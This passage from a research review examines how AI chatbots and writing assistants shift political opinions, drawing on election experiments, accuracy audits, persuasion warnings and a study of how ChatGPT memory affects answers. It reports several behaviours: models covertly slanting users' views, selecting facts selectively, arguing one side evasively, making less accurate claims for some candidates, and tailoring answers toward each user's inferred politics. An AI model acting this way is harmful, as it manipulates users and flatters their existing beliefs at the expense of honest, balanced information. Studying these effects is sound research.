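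An AI system can also influence people by helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one answer. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

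Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar effects on other political questions, including the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" and says few people realise it is happening.

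Writing assistants are hard to classify as reframing. A suggested sentence may give the writer new information, such as an argument they had never considered. It may also change the writer's view without telling them anything new, because people come to believe what they have written. Comparing people with and without an assistant measures both effects together.

### Small effects on large audiences

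Most of these effects are modest, but a small effect can still matter if enough people experience it:

total impact = number of exposures × average effect per exposure.

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) applied this idea to human-written content about COVID-19 vaccines. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how such content affected the intention to get vaccinated. They then combined the results with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 links.

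Fact-checkers had flagged some of the links as misinformation. Many others were accurate but misleading, such as a report about a healthy young person who died after a vaccination, which could make a very rare event seem common. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the unflagged content was less persuasive than the flagged misinformation but reached far more people. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* puts the total effect of the unflagged content at 46 times that of the flagged content. If an unflagged link hypothetically had a quarter of the effect of a flagged one per view, the unflagged links would have needed 4 × 46 = 184 times as many views.

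This estimate comes from a model and depends on how well effects measured in an experiment carry over to people scrolling through Facebook. It also concerns articles by journalists rather than AI, but the same reasoning applies to AI. An outright lie from a propaganda chatbot might change each person's views more than a slightly slanted summary does, yet have less effect in total if few people use the chatbot. Science News raises the same concern about many people relying on one biased writing assistant.

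The multiplication can also mislead, because a tenth exposure may not have as much effect as the first. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the effects "are modest but could compound" for frequent users. But the eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion found that repeated exposure barely changed people's views. Slants in opposite directions also cancel out in the average, as would happen if a chatbot leaned towards each user's existing views.

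The total also depends on what people would have read otherwise. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit of AI tools that summarise web pages, found less ideological slant, fear and anger in the summaries than in the original news articles. Someone who switches from partisan articles to such summaries might therefore see less slant, even if the summaries aren't perfectly neutral. The audit didn't test how readers respond. It also notes that a journalist's tone and emphasis can help readers judge how important or urgent an event is, so a calmer summary may leave out something useful.

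### Warning people about one-sided information

In theory, readers should give facts less weight when they know that a persuader has picked only the favourable ones. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate people and "may present information in a biased or selective way", while the others read no warning.

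In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with each of 1,216 people. The models argued against each person's existing view, or in a randomly chosen direction if the person was near the middle of the scale. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second, though the second estimate fell just short of statistical significance. Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%.

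A reduction of that size is about what one would expect from the reader in the earlier example who counts two facts as one. But the one-half figure is less certain than its interval suggests. When the researchers pooled the results in points rather than percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, compared with an average movement of 8.4 points among people without a warning, which would be a reduction of only about a quarter. Dividing these two averages isn't a proper estimate, because they weight the experiments differently, but it does show how much the answer depends on the method.

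In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. They could probably have worked it out from the conversation. The warnings didn't clearly reduce people's general trust in AI.

These results don't prove that people discounted selective facts in particular. The warning also mentioned mistakes and manipulation, and some participants may have reported smaller changes because they didn't want to seem easily led. Everyone who read the warning then talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, so the results also don't show whether the warning would make people doubt a balanced answer.

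*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view and was instructed not to invent evidence or deceive anyone. Among participants who had held their mistaken belief strongly and received no warning, 34% gave it up completely after the conversation.

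Other participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. A mild version reduced the average correction by 23%, and a stronger version reduced it by 28%. Only 22% of strong believers who saw the stronger version gave up their false belief. People who saw this version also wrote more and argued back more, as theories of motivated reasoning predict. The warnings partly protected false beliefs from accurate arguments in this experiment, but most of the chatbot's effect remained.

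The stronger message itself used emphasis framing. The researchers told Republicans that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and told Democrats that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a real photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party. These statements about Altman were all true, yet people in both parties became more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

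DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a general notice saying that AI systems may still be biased despite their developers' efforts. The notice weakened the correction significantly less than either partisan message did. Orchinik and Rand's general warning seems to have worked better, perhaps because it said that a model may be trying to persuade, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice described bias as an unintended fault. The two studies also covered different subjects, and neither compared the two wordings.

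### How reframing compares with true facts and false claims

On a scale from 0 to 100, the search summaries and historical accounts moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 8 points. The British chatbots that relied on information moved people by 10.6 points, and GPT-4o moved beliefs about conspiracy theories by 12 or 13 points when it was free to invent evidence. These results don't establish that reframing is less persuasive than true facts or false claims, because the first set of experiments used short texts while the others used conversations, and the issues and comparison groups also differed. The poor result of the British moral reframing prompt doesn't establish this either.

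There is better evidence that AI can persuade through selective emphasis than through rewording. Several experiments found that a one-sided selection of mostly accurate material changes opinions, but readers in each experiment could also have learned something new. Evidence that an AI can change people's minds by rewording facts they already know comes mainly from the FrameRef test, which was small and had mixed results. Some apparent effects of reframing may therefore be effects of selective information.

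None of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive new true facts, false claims or a reframing of facts they already had. In the puzzle conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, the models chose their own tactics, so counting those tactics can't show which works best.

A direct comparison of reframing, true facts and false claims would need all participants to start with the same knowledge. They could first read a short list of facts about a policy and answer questions to confirm that they understood it. One group would then read a reframed version of the list, another additional true facts, and a third invented ones. A comparison group would read about a different topic. The same model would write all the persuasive messages, at the same length and in support of the same position.

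If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment needs about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups. Four groups would require about 6,300 people, far fewer than took part in the British experiments, and adjusting for earlier opinions would reduce that number. The researchers should also ask participants what they believe about the policy's effects, to tell whether the reframed list changed how people weighed the facts or gave them a false impression of the facts.

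## Experiments on whether AI persuasion favours the left or the right

Researchers have to assign models to both sides of the same contest to find out whether AI persuasion favours one political side. Lin and colleagues did this in three national elections and one state ballot. Chatbots arguing for the more left-wing and the more right-wing candidate persuaded people by similar amounts, and chance could explain all the differences. But messages for the right-wing candidates scored lower for accuracy, by a wide margin in the United States and a narrow one in Canada.

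### Three elections and a ballot question

The American experiment took place before the 2024 presidential election. Of its 2,306 participants, 1,259 leaned towards Kamala Harris and 1,047 towards Donald Trump. Each person wrote about a policy issue or personal quality that mattered to them and gave their view of the candidates on it. The researchers then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for Harris or for Trump. They gave the chatbot the person's answers and instructed it to take a "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based" approach. The conversation had three rounds of messages and took about eight minutes. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

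In 2025 the researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. In Canada, the chatbots argued for either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland, they argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski, a centrist liberal, or Karol Nawrocki, the candidate of the right-wing Law and Justice party. Carney and Trzaskowski count as "left" here only because their opponents stood further to the right.

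Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and said how they would vote if the election were that day. Afterwards, the ratings of Americans who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those of Americans who had talked with the pro-Harris one. The corresponding gaps in Canada and Poland were about 10 points.

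As in the conspiracy studies, no comparison group talked about something else, so these gaps can't show which chatbot changed people's views more. Comparing views before and after the conversation gives a separate result for each side, but that result includes any drift in views that the chatbot didn't cause.

### Gains for each candidate

The table shows the before-and-after changes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The vote figures are in percentage points, and the preference figures are in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

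| Experiment and measure | Towards the left-wing candidate | Towards the right-wing candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, vote | 2.13 (1.21 to 3.05) | 1.41 (0.57 to 2.26) |
| Canada, vote | 4.99 (3.24 to 6.75) | 7.20 (4.48 to 9.91) |
| Canada, preference | 4.55 (2.71 to 6.39) | 5.15 (3.35 to 6.95) |
| Poland, preference | 5.24 (2.70 to 7.79) | 5.17 (2.89 to 7.45) |

In the United States, Harris gained 0.72 points more than Trump. The supplementary analyses by Lin and colleagues don't directly test this difference, but the published intervals imply a range from about 0.5 points in Trump's favour to 2 points in Harris's, so the result is compatible with no advantage for either side.

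The Canadian vote figures seem to show an advantage for the right, but they cover different groups. Half of the Canadian participants talked with a chatbot that had to avoid facts. Poilievre's 7.20 points come only from people whose chatbot could use facts, while Carney's 4.99 apparently averages both groups. Poilievre's gain without facts was 2.46 points, so his average across both groups would be about

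(7.20 + 2.46) / 2 ≈ 4.8 points,

almost the same as Carney's. The preference figures in the table all come from chatbots with the standard prompt, and they show no clear difference between the sides in Canada or Poland.

In the Polish results, which chatbot had the larger effect depended on whether participants were asked about the first round or a runoff. When asked about the first round, people who had talked with the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot were 9.5 points more likely to choose Trzaskowski than people who had talked with the pro-Nawrocki chatbot. The pro-Nawrocki group was 6.3 points more likely than the pro-Trzaskowski group to choose Nawrocki. When the same participants were asked about a runoff between the two men, the gaps were 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 points for Nawrocki.

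These experiments were too small to rule out a modest advantage for the left or the right. In Canada and Poland, the data are consistent with a true difference of about 3 points in either direction. That would matter in a close election, since political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

The effects differed much more between countries than between candidates. In the published reviews of the paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. The result fits the idea that familiar facts persuade less, but differences in the countries' party systems and levels of polarisation could also explain it.

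### Supporters and opponents

The chatbots had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate being promoted. In Canada and Poland, support for the chatbot's candidate rose by roughly 10 percentage points among people who had intended to vote for the other candidate. Existing supporters moved less, partly because many were already near the supportive end of the scale.

In the United States, the choice of chatbot affected Trump-leaning voters more than Harris-leaning voters. The regression by Lin and colleagues implies a gap between people who talked to one chatbot and people who talked to the other of about 3.7 points among those who began one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average, and 2.1 points among those who began equally far to the Harris side. The difference between these gaps was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but one of the paper's referees warned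 that a p-value of this size might not survive a correction for the many tests in the study. The Canadian and Polish results point the same way, but both could be due to chance.

Trump-leaning voters had little room to move further towards Trump, so most of their 3.7-point shift probably came from talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, which may have had stronger arguments. The American pattern, even if it is real, therefore doesn't show that these voters are easier to persuade.

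The Massachusetts experiment is better in one respect, because some of its 501 participants had a neutral conversation. The experiment concerned a 2024 ballot question on legalising and regulating psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents and strong supporters talked either with a chatbot that argued against their view or with one that argued that cats are better than dogs. Compared with the cat conversation, arguing against people's views moved opponents 14.8 points towards a yes vote and supporters 5.6 points towards a no vote. The difference between these two effects is about 9 points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 19. People without strong views were randomly assigned to hear the case for yes or for no, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart.

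Opponents of the legalisation measure may have been more open to persuasion, or the arguments for it may have been better. Drug policy also divides people within each party, so we can infer little from the result about the left and right in general. Other experiments provide no clearer evidence that one side's voters are easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues found no consistent link between political identity and persuasion in their conspiracy studies, and Fisher and colleagues found that covertly biased chatbots influenced both Democrats and Republicans.

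The American chatbots also encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote and tried to persuade the other candidate's supporters to stay at home. Encouragement raised the stated chance of voting by 2.4 points among Harris supporters and 2.6 among Trump supporters. The attempts to discourage voting had no clear effect on either group.

### A month later

More than a month after the American experiment, 84% of the participants answered a second survey. About a third of the shift in their preferences during the conversation had lasted. When Lin and colleagues assumed that everyone who didn't answer had gone back to their original view, the figure fell to a quarter.

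This method compares two changes in the same person, so it loses some of the protection of random assignment. A person whose opinion shifted for some other reason would also count as lastingly persuaded by the chatbot. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly avoids this problem. The remaining difference in preference between them was 26% of the original, or about 0.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

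The vote results conflict on which side's gains lasted. In the direct comparison, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 points more likely to choose Harris, while the two groups were equally likely to choose Trump. But when the researchers tracked individual changes, about 63% of the shifts in voting for Trump remained, compared with 50% of the shifts in voting for Harris. Neither analysis was in the original plan, so the evidence that either side had a lasting advantage is weak.

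### Arguing without facts

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoning. The table shows how this affected the before-and-after change in preference.

| Chatbot argued for | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Carney | 4.55 | 2.01 |
| Poilievre | 5.15 | 2.51 |
| Trzaskowski | 5.24 | 1.90 |
| Nawrocki | 5.17 | 0.40 |

Each of the four chatbots lost at least half its effect. The two Canadian candidates' chatbots lost almost exactly the same amount. Nawrocki's chatbot lost more than Trzaskowski's. But the intervals are wide and the researchers didn't test the difference, so there is no good evidence that either side depends more on facts.

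Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after hearing the case for Nawrocki made without facts. A weak argument may have put them off, but people who start near the end of a scale also tend to answer closer to the middle when asked again. The experiment had no neutral group to show how much of the change came from this tendency.

The prompt instructed the model to focus on the candidate's qualifications without stating specific facts about them, and it also banned critical thinking and every kind of reasoned argument. One referee called these instructions "extremely lobotomizing". The prompt restricted both facts and reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing one from the effect of removing the other. The similar condition in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments has the same problem.

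Of two other prompts in the Polish experiment, one stopped the model from tailoring its arguments to the individual, and the other removed the detailed advice on how to persuade. Neither change clearly weakened the effect.

### The size of the accuracy gap

Lin and colleagues used a Perplexity AI model with web search to rate the chatbots' messages from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Messages for the right-wing candidate scored lower in all three countries, but the gap varied widely between them.

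| Setting | Gap in accuracy score |
|---|---|
| United States, whole conversation | 22.5 points lower for Trump |
| United States, first message | about 35 points lower for Trump |
| United States, last message | about 9 points lower for Trump |
| Canada, standard prompt | about 2 points lower for Poilievre |
| Poland, standard prompt | about 6 points lower for Nawrocki |
| Massachusetts ballot question | no clear difference between yes and no |

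Vargiu and Nai, who reviewed the paper before publication, wrote that claims for right-leaning candidates were "substantially more inaccurate" across countries. That describes the American result well, but in Canada messages for both candidates scored around 80 for accuracy, and a reader would probably not notice the 2-point difference.

In a statistical model of how scores changed during the American conversations, the pro-Harris chatbot began at about 88 and stayed high, while the pro-Trump chatbot began at about 53 and rose to about 83 by the last message. The gap may have narrowed because the opening messages made broader claims about the candidate and later ones answered narrower questions, but the researchers didn't test this.

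To test whether the gap was limited to one model, the researchers gave 12 others the opening statements of 400 participants from the American experiment. Each model wrote one reply to each statement, arguing for the assigned candidate. The models included GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Meta's Llama. Replies for Trump scored lower with every model, by an average of 48.7 points.

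This shows that the American gap did not come from a fault in one company's model. However, the test covered only opening replies, which also produced the widest gap in the experiment itself. It used the same checker, so any error in the checker would appear in all 12 results. All the models date from February 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### How far to trust the checker

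In the first of two checks on the automatic ratings, the researchers had a Perplexity model rate 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already assessed. The model's ratings correlated with the professionals' average at 0.79, while the professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. The model was very good at identifying true articles when all three professionals agreed, and less good on the 93 articles where they didn't.

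This test shows that the method works on news articles, which usually report events, whereas a campaign message might say that a candidate has integrity. The researchers also validated Perplexity's Sonar Pro, but used a different version, Sonar Huge, to rate the American conversations.

For the second check, 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans rated the checker's verdicts on 80 statements from the American experiment, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 6 (agree). About 20 people rated each verdict. The average rating was 4.37, and the average for every statement was above the midpoint of 3.5, though the lowest was 3.63.

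The balanced crowd makes it less likely that the checker was just biased against Trump. But people saw the verdict before giving their opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree with it than if they had rated the statement themselves. An average can also hide a disagreement between parties. The overall figure would still have been 4.37 if Democrats had averaged 5.0 and Republicans 3.74.

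### Marked down for being one-sided

The 16 example passages that Lin and colleagues published, eight for each candidate, with the checker's scores and reasons, raise a more basic problem. Some of the low scores were for plain errors. One pro-Harris passage said she supported Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance. It scored 25 because she had dropped that policy before the 2024 campaign.

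Other passages scored just as badly without any clear factual error. A pro-Trump passage said that his school-choice policies would introduce competition, and described a mother in Las Vegas whose son had benefited from a voucher. The checker gave it 20 for leaving out the criticism that vouchers divert money from public schools, and for a one-sided account of the benefits. It found no fault with the story about the son. Another passage credited Trump's tax reforms with economic growth and scored 25, partly for a "biased selection of facts". A third scored 20 for predicting that his policies could help businesses develop cleaner technology.

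Pro-Harris passages lost marks in the same way. One that praised her openness and ethical leadership scored 0 because the checker considered it subjective and heavily biased. Among the eight passages for each candidate, the clearest factual errors were in the pro-Harris ones. But the researchers chose these passages as illustrations, so the selection can't show how common each kind of fault was.

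The checker was also inconsistent. A pro-Trump passage about taxing unrealised capital gains scored 95, even though the checker flagged its view as biased. A pro-Harris passage about abortion scored 100, although it mentioned Arizona's reinstatement of a 160-year-old ban without saying that the state had repealed the law in May 2024, months before the election. Readers could easily have concluded that the ban was still in force, so this is a possible case of paltering.

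The accuracy score therefore combines false claims with reframing and opinion. One referee raised this problem, asking whether saying that Trump managed the COVID-19 pandemic effectively is a factual claim at all. Hackenburg and colleagues reduced the problem by extracting checkable claims and rating each separately. Nobody has published such ratings for the election conversations, so it is unclear how much of the 22.5-point gap comes from false statements.

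There is some evidence on both sides about whether the checker gave vague praise lower accuracy scores. In the first messages of the American experiment, the accuracy gap between the candidates was about 38 points in conversations about personal qualities, but it was still about 31 points in conversations about policy. In Canada, however, chatbots scored nearly 5 points lower when they had to avoid specific facts, and the gap between the candidates grew from about 2 points to 7. A message with fewer factual claims has less to get wrong, so the checker may have been marking down vague praise.

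### Where the gap might come from

The researchers' main explanation is the training data. Models learn largely from the internet, and Rand says in 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* that if it contains more inaccurate claims from the right than from the left, "the models would sop up that same kind of bias". Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that studies have often found that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information than left-leaning ones.

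This would explain why models from different companies had the same problem, since they learn from much of the same text. It would explain the difference between countries only if the internet contained many more false claims supporting Trump than supporting Poilievre. That is plausible, but nobody has tested the theory by changing a model's training data and measuring the gap again.

The gap may also come from the candidates' own statements. A model that argues for a politician will tend to repeat that politician's claims, including the wrong ones. The gap would then depend on the individual candidates, and it might be smaller with a different Republican. Rand told Scientific American that the problem was worst for "the pro-Trump model". Researchers could separate the effect of the candidate from that of the ideology by having models argue for the same policies with and without Trump's name.

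A side may also have fewer favourable facts to use, which would make a model more likely to exaggerate, as in the earlier example of two chatbots with eight and four facts. The checker may also affect the scores. If the web pages it finds contain more criticism of one candidate, it will more often judge that a favourable message about that candidate omits something important, and the message's score would fall even if every sentence in it were true.

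These explanations can all be partly right. The pattern across countries suggests that something about Trump, or about how the web covers him, matters more than a general difficulty in arguing for the right. But the experiments covered only three pairs of candidates, and several of the explanations predict the same results.

### Why lower accuracy didn't bring more votes

False claims do not seem to have been especially persuasive. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers' reply to their referees, reports that the pro-Trump chatbot, which made more false claims, was no more effective than the pro-Harris chatbot, and if anything slightly less. The researchers found no association between a conversation's accuracy and how far it moved people. Conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than those about personal qualities.

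One likely reason is that participants couldn't tell which claims were wrong, as seemed to happen in the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Another may be how the checker worked. Omitting the case against a candidate lowers the accuracy score, but it doesn't make a message less convincing to someone unaware of the omission.

The researchers didn't randomly assign accuracy, so other differences may have hidden any effect it had on persuasion. If the pro-Trump chatbot had kept to the facts, it might have been more persuasive or even less so. Science News summarised the research by saying that AIs are "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying", but these election experiments don't establish that, because the chatbots were all instructed to be factual and nobody compared a truthful version with a lying one.

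### When a model argues one side better

A model can also make a weaker case for one side without stating anything false. *The AI's Poker Face* reports an experiment in which 616 people in the United Kingdom rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o. The model had to maintain one of those two views or take no particular position, but it was not told to persuade anyone. The comparison group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

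Compared with that group, the model moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when it took that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the opposite one. These shifts equal 9.6 and 3.8 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers didn't compare the two shifts directly, but the published errors suggest that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

An analysis of the transcripts by another AI model, checked against human coders, found that GPT-4o argued very differently for the two positions.

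| Share of conversations in which the model | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|
| introduced new evidence | 98% | 88% |
| used cautious, softened language | 56–66% | 89% |
| changed the subject to avoid a point | 21–27% | 55% |
| addressed the reasons of people who disagreed | 83% | 25% |

(The two ranges also cover conversations in which the model had no assigned position.)

Participants didn't seem to notice the asymmetry, as they rated the model about equally persuasive whichever position it took. The asymmetry may reflect the model's own lean, but the researchers acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far, or that participants may have felt social pressure to sound supportive of feminism.

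The asymmetry also depends on the comparison group. When the model had no assigned position, it still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Measured against those conversations, telling it to say "not far enough" added

0.96 − 0.37 = 0.59 points,

while telling it to say "too far" shifted people the other way by

0.38 + 0.37 = 0.75 points.

On this measure, the anti-feminist instruction had at least as much effect as the feminist one, despite the evasive arguments. The advantage for feminism may therefore come mainly from the model's unprompted slant, which helps the feminist position and works against the anti-feminist one. The first comparison would still matter to a campaign, because a campaign cares how many people end up on its side.

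This result comes from a single topic and a model that OpenAI has since retired. The election experiments found no comparable advantage for the left, even though they also used GPT models, possibly because their prompts gave much more detailed instructions to persuade. Those instructions could have overridden a tendency to avoid arguing for one side.

### Distrust of the persuader

Even if models argue equally well for both sides, voters on one side may trust them less. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it up to 28% less effective at correcting their economic misconceptions.

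Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them. The warnings raised suspicion in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer significant. The warnings reduced persuasion somewhat more among Democrats, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.40), and the experiment was too small to compare the parties reliably. Whether the misconception fitted the person's own party, and how strongly they identified with that party, also made no clear difference.

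Both parties therefore seem to respond to accusations of bias, but one may hear such accusations more often than the other. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Donald Trump has often called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. On the left, campaign donations from AI companies and their executives have inspired a movement called QuitGPT.

Suppose a chatbot would normally move everyone by 10 points, but politicians have told only one party's voters that it is biased against them. If the 28% reduction applied, the chatbot would move those voters by 7.2 points. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that they are naturally harder to persuade.

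Hostility could reduce the effect further. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite an earlier experiment on the Affordable Care Act in which information was half as persuasive when people had just been reminded of their party loyalties and the message was rude. In their own experiment, the conversation was polite and followed a single warning, which came from the researchers rather than a politician the participants trusted.

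The warnings also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. The researchers suggest that perceived bias may affect which models people choose. Experiments that assign everyone a chatbot can't measure that choice, or whether one party's supporters use chatbots more than the other's.

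## Evidence from chatbots and campaigns in actual use

In everyday use, people choose their own chatbot, and usually nobody has instructed it to argue for a side. Any effect on politics then depends on how its answers lean and how many people read them. Campaigns also run their own chatbots, which do argue for a side. Researchers can observe both uses without staging conversations, but they rarely learn whether anyone's opinion changed.

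### ChatGPT's answers before the midterms

A team at Princeton University checked the answers ChatGPT gave real users just before the US midterm elections of November 2026 (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The team recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intentions, which the researchers didn't pass on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

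The researchers wanted to know how memory affects the answers. Memory is a feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations, even if the person never asked it to remember them. The audit had three steps:

1. The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.
2. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which answers had used memory.
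3. The researchers compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers in the same setting.

The third step is necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing changes. If two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, memory accounts for only 0.1 points.

The actual result was about that size. Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference in slant, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory also moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. The slant changed most on questions about the news.

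The judges found that ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and think the slant, which was small and unprompted, came from selective emphasis in the answers.

Individual answers could change much more than the average. When a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for in the Senate race, the answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer scored 0 without memory. With memory, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer scored −3.

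The audit compares answers from the same account, so differences between users can't explain the effect of memory. The accounts also had real histories, whereas *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) studied ChatGPT's personalisation with invented personas. But political scientists wrote the questions, and users asking in their own words may reveal more about their politics. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison may miss part of the personalisation.

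The judges are another source of uncertainty because they too are language models, and they might rate an answer as slanted when it accurately reports bad news about tariffs. The researchers describe their results as preliminary. The evidence that answers moved towards the user's party (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence that memory changed the slant at all (p < 0.001).

### Why this would reinforce both sides

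An adviser that leans towards whatever each person already believes helps neither party much overall. Suppose 50 Democrats rate a Republican candidate at 20 out of 100 and 50 Republicans rate the candidate at 80. If personalised answers move the two groups 1 point each further apart, the ratings become 19 and 81. The average is still 50, but the gap between the groups has grown from 60 points to 62.

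One side would gain if more of its voters than the other side's used the chatbot, or if its voters responded more strongly. With 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans in the example, the average would move 0.2 points towards the Democratic side.

This balance concerns only the change that memory causes, and the answers may have leaned one way even without memory. If ChatGPT's answers without memory scored −0.5 for everyone, a shift of 0.08 would give Democrats answers at −0.58 and Republicans answers at −0.42. The two groups would then get different answers, but both sets would still favour the Democrats.

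Columbia Journalism Review cites a study by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton that describes a feedback loop in which sycophantic answers make users more and more confident. The magazine also reports interviews in which all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased. People who think AI is less biased have little reason to discount what a chatbot emphasises.

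But an audit of answers can't show whether the loop exists, because that depends on what readers come to believe. A reader may skim a slightly slanted answer, distrust it, or already know everything in it. The 0.10 standard deviations describe variation among answers, so they aren't comparable to the 0.25 standard deviations by which one-sided search summaries moved people's attitudes in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

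A rough calculation suggests that the effect of a single answer is tiny. Those search summaries moved attitudes by about 8 points out of 100. If a completely one-sided answer, scoring 3 on the judges' scale, had the same effect, and weaker slants had proportionally weaker effects, a shift of 0.08 would move opinion by

8 × 0.08 / 3 ≈ 0.2 points.

Both assumptions are guesses, and the calculation leaves out repeated use.

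### How a political bias audit works

The Princeton team used people's own accounts because most audits don't. A standard audit sends a fixed questionnaire to a model through its API, the interface programmers use, and places the answers on a left-right scale. Products such as ChatGPT add their own instructions, search tools and memory, so users may see different answers from those an audit collects.

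*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* used three questionnaires, including the 62-statement Political Compass Test. Strong agreement with a right-wing statement scores +2, strong agreement with a left-wing one scores −2, and a model's position is its average score. All six models scored on the left, between −1.23 and −0.42. The test has 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones, so a model that tended to agree with everything would have scored on the right.

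The largest questionnaire had 1,540 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. The researchers compared each model's answers to these with those of real Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to the Democrats on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that most divided the parties.

Most earlier audits had found the same left lean. The table shows how far that lean shifted when the prompt described the questioner's politics. It covers the 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most.

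| How the prompt described the questioner | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A model that already gives the Democratic answer to three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left, which explains some of the imbalance. The researchers also suggest that the models already answer as if an academic were asking. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked which answer this unnamed questioner wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a declared progressive. Telling the models that the questioner was a university researcher barely changed their answers, which is consistent with this explanation.

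On this account, part of the left lean is a guess about the audience, but one of the study's checks limits how much this guess can explain. On the 30 most divisive questions, describing the questioner as an ordinary American or a retiree moved answers to the right by only about 0.03 on the study's index, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. Describing the questioner as a student doing homework made no real difference. The models therefore kept most of their left lean with people who had no obvious politics.

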